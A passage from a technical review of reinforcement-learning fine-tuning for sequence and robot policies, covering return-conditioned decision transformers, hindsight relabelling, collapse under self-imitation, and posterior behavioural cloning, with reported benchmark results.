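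*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) reports a similar result. In a small test, action prediction alone could not find better actions that were missing from the data, while methods that also used a Q-function could.

*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* tried raising the requested return gradually, so that the network would never have to guess far beyond its data, and found that this did not solve the problem well. Still, the slope argument is strongest when the requested return lies outside the data. In the fixed-reward three-action task, a network needs no slope if it has learned which action goes with a return of 1.0.

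### What the bound can prove

The paper also offers a theoretical explanation based on Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee. It shows that the training data cover high requested returns poorly, and that 1/α_f grows quickly as the requested return rises.

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, and that the request is at least as high as the best return in the data. It also starts from a uniform prior over the probability that a new episode would beat that best return. Since none of the recorded episodes did, this probability is likely to be small, which limits the variance of the returns. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

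α_f ≤ variance / (f − V)²

where V is the average return of the data-collecting policy. Doubling the distance between the request and the average cuts this limit to a quarter, so 1/α_f grows at least as fast as the square of the request. This holds with high probability when the possible returns form a discrete set. For continuous returns, α_f is a probability density, which could have a tall, narrow spike. The paper rules this out by assuming that the density changes at a limited rate beyond the best recorded return, and the power drops from 2 to 1.5.

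The paper then concludes that the actual return must decrease as the request rises, in order to fit the bound. This does not follow. Rearranged, the guarantee is

J(π_f) ≥ E[f(s₁)] − ε (1/α_f + 2) H²

Suppose that H = 20 and ε = 0.001, as before, and that a quarter of the episodes earned 9 points and a sixteenth earned 13. Asking for 9 guarantees at least 9 − 2.4 = 6.6 points, and asking for 13 guarantees at least 13 − 7.2 = 5.8. The guarantee is weaker for the higher request, but the policy asked for 13 may still earn close to that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that their bound is tight up to a constant factor, so some tasks have a shortfall of that size, but not necessarily all.

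The bound also does not explain the failure in the one-state problem, because its guarantee does not apply there. No recorded action earns 1, so α_f is 0 and the coverage condition is not met. For any return the data do contain, the shortfall would be 0, since rewards are deterministic and ε is therefore 0.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues' separate bound on how much imperfect training can reduce performance supports the paper's explanation better. It also contains the factor 1/α_f, but it has no ε, so it matters in deterministic tasks too. If one episode in a thousand earned the requested return, a dataset of a thousand episodes has about one example of it, and the network can make large errors there while its average loss is small. But the bound is only an upper limit on the damage, so the evidence that high requests do fail in fine-tuning has to come from experiments.

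### Where conditioning works

Many benchmark tasks are deterministic or nearly so, and return conditioning does well on them when the data include good episodes. On the three medium-expert locomotion datasets, Emmons and colleagues' return-conditioned policy averaged 100.0 and conservative Q-learning averaged 99.1. With data from random policies, they averaged 3.8 and 10.1, respectively. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return conditioning could beat value-based methods on a pen-turning task with only 25 human demonstrations, too few to train stable critics.

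Repeated online training can also lead to optimal behaviour. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves this in deterministic environments for methods that repeatedly act on a request, relabel the episodes with what they achieved, and refit the policy. For a version that closely resembles the online decision transformer, it also proves that behaviour stays near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. In other environments, a tiny change in the environment can cause a sudden change in performance. The analysis covers finite environments and leaves out network errors and limited samples, so it does not rule out a stall like the one in the one-state problem.

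*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by dropping the consistency condition. At each step, the method requests the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from the current state. In the junction example, the request is 0 at the front door but changes to 1 at the junction, so the robot now turns left and succeeds half the time instead of never. In deterministic tasks, this policy is at least as good as any policy with consistent requests. An extension that looks further ahead can find the best policy the data support, given enough steps.

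The method still needs good returns to be common enough in the data. For larger tasks, it estimates a high percentile of the recorded returns-to-go instead of looking up the maximum. In a navigation test where 10% of the episodes showed the way to the goal, the 95th percentile produced stitching and the 85th did not. When only 1% of the episodes showed the way, Liu and colleagues had to use the 99th percentile. Luck also remains a problem, because the highest recorded return in the first gambling task is still 1.

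On locomotion tasks, the new requests helped the weaker model more. Averaged over nine datasets, a simple network scored 58.2 with the best of three fixed rules for setting the request and 66.9 with the new requests. A decision transformer improved from 74.7 to 76.5. Adding a Q-function brought the average to 84.9. On the two medium AntMaze datasets, the simple network scored 0.5 or less out of 100 even with the new requests, so provable stitching did not carry over to a hard maze.

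*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses a Q-function during training to link higher requested returns to better actions. It proves that when the requested return is extremely high, its policy behaves like one trained to choose actions with high estimated value. A user can then safely request a higher return than any in the data, as long as the Q-function's estimates are good.

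## What happens when a policy keeps imitating its own replay buffer?

A decision transformer can be trained online without changing its loss. It runs in the environment, the new episodes enter the training data, and the network keeps learning to predict the recorded actions. *Online Decision Transformer* turned this procedure into a complete algorithm, which later work on fine-tuning sequence policies often uses as a baseline.

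### The algorithm step by step

With the paper's settings for locomotion tasks, fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Fill the replay buffer with the 1,000 offline episodes that have the highest returns.
2. Run one episode with the current policy, requesting twice the return that an expert earns and sampling each action at random from the policy's distribution.
3. Add the new episode to the buffer and delete the oldest one.
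4. Make 300 gradient updates, each on a batch of 256 stretches of up to 20 steps from the buffer. Label every stretch with the returns-to-go that its episode really achieved.
5. Go back to step 2.

The labelling in step 4 is hindsight return relabelling. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the requested return is 7,200. If the robot earns 1,500 and falls over, the program changes the first return-to-go from 7,200 to 1,500 and recomputes the later ones from the rewards that followed. With the original label, the network would wrongly learn that these actions go with a return of 7,200. The method adapts an older technique for reaching goals, in which a robot that misses its target still provides a correct example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

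The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, with a condition that stops the policy from becoming too certain. The average *entropy* of its action distributions, a measure of their spread, must be at least β. For one dimension of a Gaussian, the entropy is log σ + 1.42. The paper sets β to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for Hopper. That works out to −1 per dimension, or a σ of about 0.09 if all dimensions have the same spread. Because the condition applies to the average over a stretch of steps, the policy can be nearly deterministic at some steps if it varies more at others. The full loss is

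average of −log π(a | s, g) − λ × average entropy of π

where g is the return-to-go. The weight λ rises while the entropy is below β and falls while it is above, but never below zero.

Neither part of this loss contains a reward. Rewards affect training through the labels g and the choice of the first 1,000 episodes. The program samples episodes in proportion to their length and then picks a random position within the episode, so every recorded step gets about the same weight, as in ordinary cloning. The paper likens the length-based sampling to weighting by return, because longer episodes usually earn more in several of these tasks, but picking a random position leaves steps from longer episodes with no extra weight.

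### What the loss becomes at convergence

The paper doesn't prove that this procedure converges, but it describes what happens if it does. As the policy settles, its new episodes replace the old ones until the buffer contains only episodes from the current policy. The average of −log π over a policy's own actions is its entropy, so both terms of the loss become the policy's entropy, with weights of 1 and −λ. In the paper's runs, λ settled between 0 and 1. It went to zero in a Hopper run and reached the same positive value in five runs on Walker, a two-legged robot, from starting values between 1 and 100. The paper concludes that the loss then amounts to behaviour cloning on the policy's own trajectories.

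Without relabelling, this would be a dead end, since cloning one's own unselected actions gives an update that averages zero. The entropy term can still widen the distribution, but it does so without regard to reward. With relabelling, the loss becomes

average of −log π(a | s, achieved return), with a drawn from π(a | s, requested return)

The program asks the policy for a return of 7,200, then trains it to repeat the resulting actions when asked for the return it actually earned, such as 1,500 or 1,800. The paper describes this as matching the behaviour under all the achieved returns with the behaviour under the single requested return.

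The labels help as long as different actions earn different returns. In the three-action task with fixed rewards, suppose a user requests 2.0 and the policy still tries all three actions. Relabelling attaches 0.2 to every A, 0.5 to every B and 1.0 to every C, so the network learns what each action earns. If the policy has narrowed to A alone, every example pairs A with 0.2, and the network can't learn how A compares with B or C. Relabelling therefore provides less information as a policy converges and its achieved returns bunch together.

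The paper's Hopper run fits this analysis. Before fine-tuning, higher requests produced higher returns, up to a request of about 0.85 in the paper's units. After fine-tuning, requests above about 0.1 all produced roughly the same return, except that very large ones lowered it slightly. The policy had collapsed many behaviours into one. That is harmless if the remaining behaviour is good, as it was here, with an average score of 97.5. But once every reasonable request produces the same actions, requesting a higher return no longer gives the policy anything new to learn from.

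Relabelling also matters on the same task. When the researchers switched it off, the return quickly levelled out well below that of the full method.

### Requests that the policy can meet

Relabelled imitation has a stronger justification when the policy sometimes achieves the return it was asked for. Štrupl and colleagues, whose proof for deterministic environments covers a simplified version of this algorithm, also write out what one round of relabelling and refitting does. If training uses only the episodes that met their request g, the new policy is

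new π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, g, a) × π(a | s, g)

where Q is the probability of achieving g after taking action a, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Each action's probability grows according to how often the action works. This is *reward-weighted regression*, an older algorithm that repeatedly clones the policy's own rollouts with weights proportional to their returns. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it reaches an optimal policy if there is no neural network to introduce approximation errors. When rewards are 0 or 1, as in the second version of the three-action task, it is the same as repeatedly cloning the successes.

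Full relabelling also trains on episodes that missed their request. This uses far more of the data, but it mixes in actions that the policy chose while pursuing other returns, and the guarantee no longer holds. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) disproved convergence to the optimal policy for a wide class of stochastic environments.

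The online decision transformer is conditioned on a target of twice the expert's return. In practice no episode reaches that target, so the network has to extrapolate from episodes labeled with lower returns. This did little harm in the experiments. Setting the target to the expert's return gave 95.7 on Hopper-medium, against 97.5 for twice that return, and a target that tracked the best returns in the buffer did worse than the fixed one.

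A buffer that favours high returns can help or hurt. If returns can only be 0 or 1, it gradually fills with episodes in which the policy was asked for a return of 1 and achieved it, and the method becomes reward-weighted regression. Štrupl and colleagues also describe a case where favouring high returns hurts. In that case, moderate returns are easy to get, but high returns are rare even with the best actions, and most attempts at them reach a dead end. The buffer keeps the lucky attempts, and requests based on them lead the policy away from aiming for moderate returns, which would have earned more on average.

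Relabelling also causes problems when a policy-gradient loss replaces the imitation loss. PPO and GRPO, for example, reuse recent rollouts for several updates. To correct for changes in the policy since the rollout, they multiply each update by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Suppose the policy took an action that had a probability of 0.5 under the requested return, but relabelling then substitutes a return under which the old policy gave that action a probability of 0.01. If the new policy gives it 0.03 under the substituted return, the ratio is 3, even if the action's probability under the requested return hasn't changed.

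*Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) reports that these ratios became highly unstable with relabelling. GRPO improved for a while on Hopper and then collapsed, and it never learned a task in which a simulated hand opens a door. Removing the relabelling made training more stable and raised the return on both tasks. Relabelling therefore helps an imitation loss but harms this type of policy gradient, so a method that combines the two has to keep their labels separate.

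### The original results

*Online Decision Transformer* compares its method with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains a critic and uses it to weight the imitation loss. Both methods had 200,000 online steps per task. These are the average normalised scores over ten runs:

| Dataset | Before | After | Gain | IQL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 67.0 | 97.5 | +30.6 | +3.0 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 86.6 | 88.9 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
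| Walker-medium | 72.2 | 76.8 | +4.6 | +0.4 |
| Walker-medium-replay | 68.9 | 76.9 | +7.9 | −3.1 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 42.7 | 42.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 40.0 | 40.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Ant-medium | 91.3 | 90.8 | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| Ant-medium-replay | 86.6 | 91.6 | +5.0 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 555.3 | 605.0 | +49.7 | +5.6 |

The summed gain is about nine times IQL's, which is evidence that supervised fine-tuning can work. But more than 60% of the gain comes from Hopper-medium. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 2.7 points, and there was none on HalfCheetah-medium or Ant-medium. IQL also started higher, so its final total of 597.7 is close to the 605.0 from supervised fine-tuning.

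On the simplest AntMaze dataset, the method's success rate rose from 53.1 to 88.5, while IQL's rose from 87.1 to 89.5. On a more varied dataset from the same maze, the method's success rate rose from 50.2 to either 56.0 or 58.2 (the paper reports both figures), while IQL's fell by 7.6 points.

The "before" scores may not be the true starting points of fine-tuning. The paper lists 100,000 pretraining updates for its offline models but only 5,000 to 10,000 for the models it fine-tuned, because pretraining to convergence could harm exploration. The gains therefore seem to be the difference between the score of a fully pretrained policy and that of a policy that had much less pretraining before it went online.

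On HalfCheetah, the fine-tuned decision transformer stayed at 42.2, while soft actor-critic, which started with no offline data, reached 55.7 in the same 200,000 steps. Better behaviour was therefore possible, so a lack of it can't explain why the decision transformer stopped improving.

The size of the buffer is a partial explanation. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so 200,000 steps of fine-tuning add only 200 episodes, and 800 of the buffer's 1,000 episodes are still offline data at the end. Choosing the best offline episodes doesn't help either, because the medium dataset contains exactly 1,000 episodes and all of them go in. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so they can be shorter. The buffer therefore turns over faster, and the dataset has more episodes than the buffer can hold, so the worst are left out. This selection seems to matter little, though, since filling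 the buffer with random episodes gave only slightly lower returns.

This also means the benchmark runs on HalfCheetah never came close to the situation in the convergence analysis, where the buffer contains only the policy's own behaviour. The policy stalled in these runs largely because it failed to move away from old data.

### How narrow data make a narrower policy

A buffer full of a policy's own behaviour has a different problem. When a policy clones its own actions, its action probabilities stay the same on average, but in any single run they drift, and the policy tends to end up using fewer actions. If each round of the earlier three-action task with fixed rewards collects 100 fresh actions and refits the policy exactly to them, the frequencies change by chance from round to round, and an action whose probability reaches zero never comes back.

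The probability that two sampled actions differ starts at 0.43 and falls by an average of 1% per round, to about 0.16 after 100 rounds. Eventually every run settles on a single action. Because the samples are interchangeable, the chance that a run settles on a given action equals that action's initial probability, so 70% of runs end with A, 29% with B and 1% with C. Most runs therefore finish with a return of 0.2, below the initial 0.295, even though no update was biased against reward.

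The same thing happens with a Gaussian, where each refit to n of its own samples multiplies the variance by (n − 1)/n on average. Real training doesn't refit the network exactly, and a large buffer slows the shrinkage, but the variance still tends to shrink. The online decision transformer's entropy condition counteracts this by keeping the policy's standard deviation from getting too small. With a small network, a deterministic version without this condition started to lose performance after about 600,000 online steps, while the stochastic version remained stable. The deterministic version's performance fell sooner with a larger network.

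Some of the narrowing happens before a policy goes online. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a robot arm to move a chess king between named squares. The trained policies' gripper paths varied less than those of either the human operator or the scripted expert that supplied the demonstrations. A policy that then cloned its own rollouts would start from this reduced variety.

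In a task with many steps, a narrow policy also visits fewer states, so it collects less varied data, and the next round of cloning produces an even narrower policy. The narrow data also limits the critic, if there is one. A robot that always pushes a caught charger plug forward collects no data on backing off to realign it. The critic can then estimate the value of pushing quite accurately but has no basis for comparing it with realigning, so it can't indicate how the policy should change.

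Keeping more old data in the buffer slows the narrowing but pulls the policy back towards its earlier versions. Suppose the three-action policy's return has risen from 0.295 to 0.756, and half of the buffer comes from each policy. The imitation loss is lowest when the policy matches this mixture, which has a return of about 0.53. Return labels soften this effect, since old actions keep their old, lower returns, but they can't remove it once the network has stopped responding to the labels. Old data also can't supply an action that no version of the policy tried. For example, the buffer in the one-step task of *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* never contains the best action.

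### Robots trained on their own successes

Keeping only successful episodes makes the data depend on reward again, which is enough for steady improvement in the simple tasks above. Experiments with large robot models have been much less encouraging.

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) took a VLA that solved about 63% of the trials in a simulated object-placing task and trained it for 2,000 more steps on its own successful episodes. Its success rate fell by between 0.13 and 0.30 at all three learning rates they tried. Training on the original demonstrations instead raised it by 0.31, and an equal mixture changed it by +0.06, which was within the margin of error. When they passed the demonstrations through the same recording process as the robot's episodes, the model still improved by 0.25, so the damage came from the episodes themselves rather than a fault in how the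 system stored them.

The filter seems to have been weak because success depended mostly on where the objects were, and hardly at all on which actions the policy sampled. When the researchers repeated each start position with six random seeds, all six attempts ended the same way in 93% of cases. Keeping the successes therefore selects easy start positions rather than better actions, and the policy gets more practice only where it already succeeds. This explains why there was little to gain, but not why the policy became so much worse.

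Self-imitation sometimes improved the policy. In the full experiment, a policy collected episodes, a classifier picked out the apparent successes, and the policy trained on those alone. The new policy was then compared with the old one in a separate test, under conditions not used in training, and was kept only if the improvement was statistically clear. Of 45 updates, 12 were kept, with an average gain of 0.147. The same training can help in one round and hurt in the next. Testing each update and undoing the bad ones also selects by reward, but it selects whole policies instead of episodes.

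Kripner and Straka added the policy's successful rollouts to the demonstrations and trained a new model from the base VLA on both. They tried this with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 rollouts, and again with 10,000 of each. The policies that generated the rollouts had success rates of 32% and 60%, respectively. The extra data improved success by about three percentage points at two intermediate training lengths, which is roughly the uncertainty from 1,000 trials, and gave no improvement at the longest. The demonstrations probably kept the policy from collapsing, but adding the rollouts had no measurable benefit. The study covers one task with a single training run per setting, so it could have missed a small benefit.

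### Cloning after the offline data are gone

The clearest test of the feedback loop comes from Islam and colleagues, who pretrained policies on 35 simulated tasks, including arranging cubes, solving a button puzzle, dribbling a ball with a four-legged robot and walking a humanoid through mazes. They then deleted the offline dataset and fine-tuned the policies for a million steps with online data only.

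The researchers tested three methods, all with a flow-matching network that learns by cloning. In IFQL, this network proposes 32 or 64 actions in each state, and the robot takes the one with the highest critic estimate. QC does the same with chunks of five actions. FQL trains an additional, faster network to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to the flow network's actions. For each method, the researchers compared continuing to train the flow network to clone the online data with freezing it at the start of fine-tuning. The critic kept learning in both cases.

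Freezing gave better results across all three methods, with the largest improvement for IFQL. The researchers also let cloning run for a while before stopping it. These are the final success rates on two of the tasks:

| Cloning stops after | Arranging two cubes | Dribbling a ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
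| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Performance was best when imitation stopped immediately and worst when it never stopped, but there was no steady decline in between. Even stopping after 800,000 steps recovered much of the lost performance, so the flow network must still have contained useful behaviour at that point. The differences among the middle rows are small enough to be due to chance, because the experiments used only three seeds per task.

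The severity of the collapse varies across the paper's experiments. In separate FQL runs on the same two domains, continued cloning ended with a success rate of 0 on both, while freezing gave 0.98 and 0.30.

The policies collapsed at every cloning-loss weight tested, from 0.1 to 10 times the default. The researchers conclude that the objective itself is at fault, not its strength. For IFQL, though, the test is weaker than it looks. The flow network has no other loss, and the Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so multiplying the loss by 10 hardly changes the network's steps. Stopping the cloning is much better evidence because it removes the updates.

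When the pretrained policy first collected 25,000 transitions without training, continued cloning no longer drove success to near zero. So part of the collapse comes from the very small, repetitive buffer at the beginning of fine-tuning. But the frozen version still did far better from the same start, so a larger buffer does not make cloning useful.

### Tracing the collapse

The researchers tracked the damage by testing the networks on held-out offline data. With continued cloning, the flow network's error in predicting the offline actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps, so it was quickly forgetting its pretraining. The actions it proposed became more alike, both within a given state and across states. In their online episodes, the robots explored less and repeated the same failures.

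The critic also deteriorated. The researchers measured the gap between its average estimates for actions from the best 20% and the worst 20% of offline episodes. This gap shrank when cloning continued and persisted when cloning stopped. The cloning loss does not train the critic directly, so it must have harmed the critic through the data that the policy collected. This is good evidence for the loop as a whole, although the researchers measured the gap on offline data, and a critic trained only on new experience might forget some of that data anyway.

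The running averages that Adam carries over from pretraining did not cause the collapse. They could have made the early online steps too large or too small, but resetting them left success at 0 in all six collapsed configurations. The gradients shrank greatly as soon as cloning moved to online data, as expected when a network predicts its own actions. Adam scales small gradients back up, which may be one reason the weights kept drifting with so little left to learn.

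Freezing works only if the frozen network still produces meaningfully different actions for the critic to choose from. When the researchers replaced IFQL's flow network with a Gaussian, whose samples are mostly variations on a single action, performance stayed flat even without cloning. They also removed the cloning term from ReBRAC, an actor-critic method with a Gaussian policy, and its performance still collapsed. That result is weaker evidence about the shape of the distribution, because ReBRAC has no frozen network. FQL's performance also fell to 0 when its fast network no longer had to stay close to the frozen one.

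The offline data doesn't have to be good for this to work. IFQL improved with a frozen network even after pretraining on deliberately noisy or exploratory data. The same pattern of collapse and rescue appeared with 300 demonstrations from six human operators of differing skill. All of these tests were in simulation, with the same physics in pretraining and fine-tuning. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a network that can't learn new actions could become a handicap if the robot or its surroundings changed.

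In these experiments, policies that continued cloning online generally did well when the offline data stayed in the buffer, where the cloning loss continues to fit the original behaviour. They often did slightly better than frozen policies without the data. The exception was a diffusion policy on the ball-dribbling task. Its success fell towards zero under continued cloning, even though the whole offline dataset was still available, while the frozen version improved steadily.

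## Does imitation leave out the actions that improvement needs?

Freezing the imitation policy helped in Islam and colleagues' experiments because the frozen network still gave the critic a range of actions to choose from. Freezing can't help if that range never included a good action. Pretraining determines the range, so the cause of a stall may precede online training.

### Actions that never get tried

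The policy gradient can't raise an action's probability from 0, however good the action is, because the gradient multiplies the action's advantage by that probability. Rollouts that never contain the action also give no evidence about its reward.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one version of a language model produced a target sequence 42.8% of the time before reinforcement learning and 100% afterwards. Two other versions started at 0% and never produced the target during training. In an easier experiment, the unmodified model failed with sparse rewards but succeeded with dense ones, which give feedback on partial progress. A policy can therefore learn a behaviour it never shows at first, provided the rewards guide it there in steps.

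Wagenmaker and colleagues define *coverage* by comparing a policy π with the demonstrator β. The policy has coverage γ if, in every state and for every action,

π(a | s) ≥ γ × β(a | s)

Finding one of the demonstrator's actions then takes at most about 1/γ times as many samples as it would with the demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes an action once in 20 visits and γ is 0.1, the policy takes it at least once in 200 visits on average.

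Coverage of the demonstrator's actions is a minimum requirement. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, a policy without it can't even match the demonstrator after fine-tuning. But coverage doesn't guarantee fast fine-tuning, and it doesn't help with actions the demonstrator never takes.

### What small datasets leave out

When cloning reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, it gives any action missing from the data a probability of 0. If the demonstrator sometimes takes such an action, γ is 0.

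The proof that this can make improvement impossible uses a one-step task with three actions. The demonstrator takes the first action 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. Only the second action earns a reward in one version of the task, and only the third does in the other. With 16 demonstrations, there is a 52% chance that neither rare action appears in the data.

The cloned policy then always takes the first action and earns nothing. Its rollouts are identical in both versions, so collecting more of them can't reveal which action to switch to. Any method that learns only from these rollouts will lose at least half of the achievable reward in one of the two versions. The demonstrator also does badly, earning only 0.02 on average, but its occasional rewards would show which action is worth repeating.

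Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly 0. In practice, the problem is a probability so small that the action never appears in the available rollouts.

Taking a random action with some small probability α gives every action a chance, but it also causes mistakes in states where the demonstrations already show what to do. Suppose a task has 50 steps with two possible actions at each, and any wrong action ruins the episode. With α = 0.05, an otherwise perfect policy makes a mistake on 2.5% of steps and finishes only 28% of its episodes. To finish 95% of them, α can be at most about 0.002. In a state where the useful action is missing from the data, the policy would then try that action only about once in a thousand visits.

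Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If the noisy policy has to keep the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning, there are tasks in which γ can be no larger than about

H² S log T / (A T)

This is the earlier bound on cloning's shortfall (for H steps, S states and T demonstrated episodes) divided by the number of actions, A. More demonstrations tighten the performance guarantee, so it allows less noise.

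### Counting actions that were not seen

It is cheaper to add variation only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. Wagenmaker and colleagues start by treating every possible set of action probabilities as equally likely. They then update this assumption on the demonstrations with Bayes' rule and average over the possibilities that remain. In a state that the demonstrator visited, the result is

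(number of times the demonstrator took the action + 1) / (number of visits + A)

Suppose the demonstrator visited a state ten times, taking action A seven times, B three times and C never:

| Action | Times taken | Cloned policy | Posterior policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.70 | 8/13 ≈ 0.615 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 4/13 ≈ 0.308 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/13 ≈ 0.077 |

Ten visits without C are weak evidence that the demonstrator never takes it, because a demonstrator who takes C 10% of the time has a 35% chance of producing the same result. If the counts were 70, 30 and 0, the posterior policy would give C a probability of only 1/103, so the extra variation fades as evidence accumulates.

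If A, B and C earn 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, the cloned policy's expected return is 0.29 and the posterior policy's is about 0.354. Under the posterior policy, the policy gradient also raises C's logit, slightly faster than it raises B's. If C earned nothing, the posterior policy's return would be about 0.277, only slightly below the cloned policy's 0.29.

The performance guarantee applies to a mixture of the two policies that gives the posterior policy a weight of at most 1/A and at most 1/H. The bound on the mixture's shortfall is the same as for ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. Ignoring logarithms, the mixture's coverage of rarely taken actions is about 1/(A + H), whereas coverage with uniform noise shrinks in proportion to T. Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can achieve coverage much above 1/A in every task.

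### Adding noise where the data are thin

A robot almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice, so its designers can't count actions state by state. *Posterior behavioural cloning* estimates the uncertainty with an ensemble of networks instead:

1. Make several versions of the dataset by drawing demonstrations, or individual steps, at random with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
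2. Train a separate network on each version to predict the action.
3. In each state, measure how much the networks' predictions differ, and in which directions.
4. Train the final policy by ordinary cloning, but add fresh random noise to each recorded action whenever it appears in a batch. The noise has the same spread and directions as the disagreement in that state.

The final policy learns to copy the demonstrator closely where the networks agree and learns a wider range of actions where they disagree. The whole procedure is supervised learning and needs no rewards.

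The method has an exact justification in a simplified case. Suppose the demonstrator's actions in a state vary around an unknown mean with standard deviation σ, and our initial uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of 1. After n recorded actions, the added noise should have variance σ² / (σ² + n). For σ = 0.2, its standard deviation is about 0.20 after one recorded action and 0.02 after a hundred. In real tasks, ensembles only approximate this variance, and the strength of the noise has to be tuned. In a simulated lifting task, too much noise hurt both the pretrained policy and the fine-tuned one.

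### The gain after pretraining

The largest test used 16 simulated kitchen tasks from Libero, a robot benchmark. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a single diffusion policy on 25 demonstrations of each task. They ran it up to 2,000 times on a task and trained a critic on the successes and failures. In the final evaluation, the critic picked the best of 32 proposed actions at each decision, as in IFQL. This method, called *best-of-N selection*, doesn't change the policy's weights, so the result depends heavily on whether the policy proposes good actions.

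These are the average success rates, in percent:

| Pretraining | Before selection | After 1,000 rollouts | After 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Equal noise in every state | 20.9 | 43.1 | 47.6 |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5 | 55.1 | 63.4 |

The three policies look almost the same before selection, but posterior cloning then gains 39.9 points, while ordinary cloning gains 14.1. Equal noise gives part of the benefit and lowers the starting score by only 1.3 points, so the trade-off in the theory was fairly mild here.

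The advantage was smaller on Robomimic, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. After 2,000 rollouts, posterior cloning beat ordinary cloning by 81.3 to 68.1 at lifting a cube and by 84.5 to 76.9 at moving a can. On a harder task with a square nut, the scores were 56.8 and 54.4, a difference within the margin of error.

The researchers also trained a real robot arm on ten human demonstrations of putting corn in a pot. They let each policy practise for 100 rollouts on this task and another 100 on picking up a banana, then used best-of-N selection:

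| Task | Pretraining | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up banana | Ordinary | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Pick up banana | Posterior | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Put corn in pot | Ordinary | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Put corn in pot | Posterior | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With so few trials, the banana result alone could be due to chance. The corn result is stronger, although the posterior policy was already ahead before selection.

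Posterior cloning also helped with methods that do more than select. With DPPO, a policy-gradient method that changes a diffusion policy's weights, posterior cloning needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success on the square-nut task. With DSRL, which steers a fixed diffusion policy by choosing its input noise, posterior cloning led to efficient learning on Libero tasks where ordinary cloning made little progress.

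Why the extra variation helps is less clear than the theory suggests. In the lifting task, the researchers separated the policy that collected data for the critic from the one that proposed actions at the end:

| Data collected by | Actions proposed by | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | Ordinary policy | 68.1% |
| Ordinary policy | Posterior policy | 82.7% |
| Posterior policy | Ordinary policy | 29.4% |
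| Posterior policy | Posterior policy | 81.3% |

The posterior policy's actions mattered, not its exploration. Ordinary rollouts evidently gave the critic enough information to rank actions that the ordinary policy seldom proposed. The cloned policy's main weakness in this task was therefore that it offered the critic too few good actions to choose from. The test covers only one simple task, so exploration may matter more where useful actions are harder to find.

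### More training, fewer options

Long pretraining can also remove options the network had earlier. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts from the same starting position succeeds, averaged over starting positions. Pass@1 is therefore the ordinary success rate.

Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every starting position, while another always succeeds from half of them and never from the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is 99.9% for the first policy and still 50% for the second. Fine-tuning can reinforce the first policy's successes from every position, but the second policy succeeds only from positions where it has nothing left to improve. The VLA in Huang and colleagues' experiments was close to the second case, since its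 repeated attempts from one position nearly always ended the same way.

Sun, Simchowitz and Song trained diffusion policies on five simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and a VLA on 65 kitchen tasks. In both settings, pass@k with a large k peaked earlier in pretraining than pass@1 and could then fall while pass@1 kept rising. The policies became more reliable from easy positions but lost their occasional successes from hard ones.

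They then compared an earlier checkpoint with the final one from the same run. The two had similar pass@1, but the earlier one had higher pass@k for large k. On two tasks, they collected the same number of rollouts from each checkpoint, added the successes to the demonstrations and trained new policies. Success rates were 37.1% and 55.8% when starting from the earlier checkpoint, compared with 32.1% and 50.2% from the final one. Reinforcement learning also worked better when it started from the earlier checkpoint.

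Overfitting seems to be the cause. Two policies trained on separate sets of 200 demonstrations first converged in their predictions for new situations, then drifted apart as each fitted the details of its own data. This also helps explain why *Online Decision Transformer* kept its pretraining phase short before going online. *From Prior to Pro* (Sun and Song, 2026) likewise stops imitation early to keep the policy's actions diverse.

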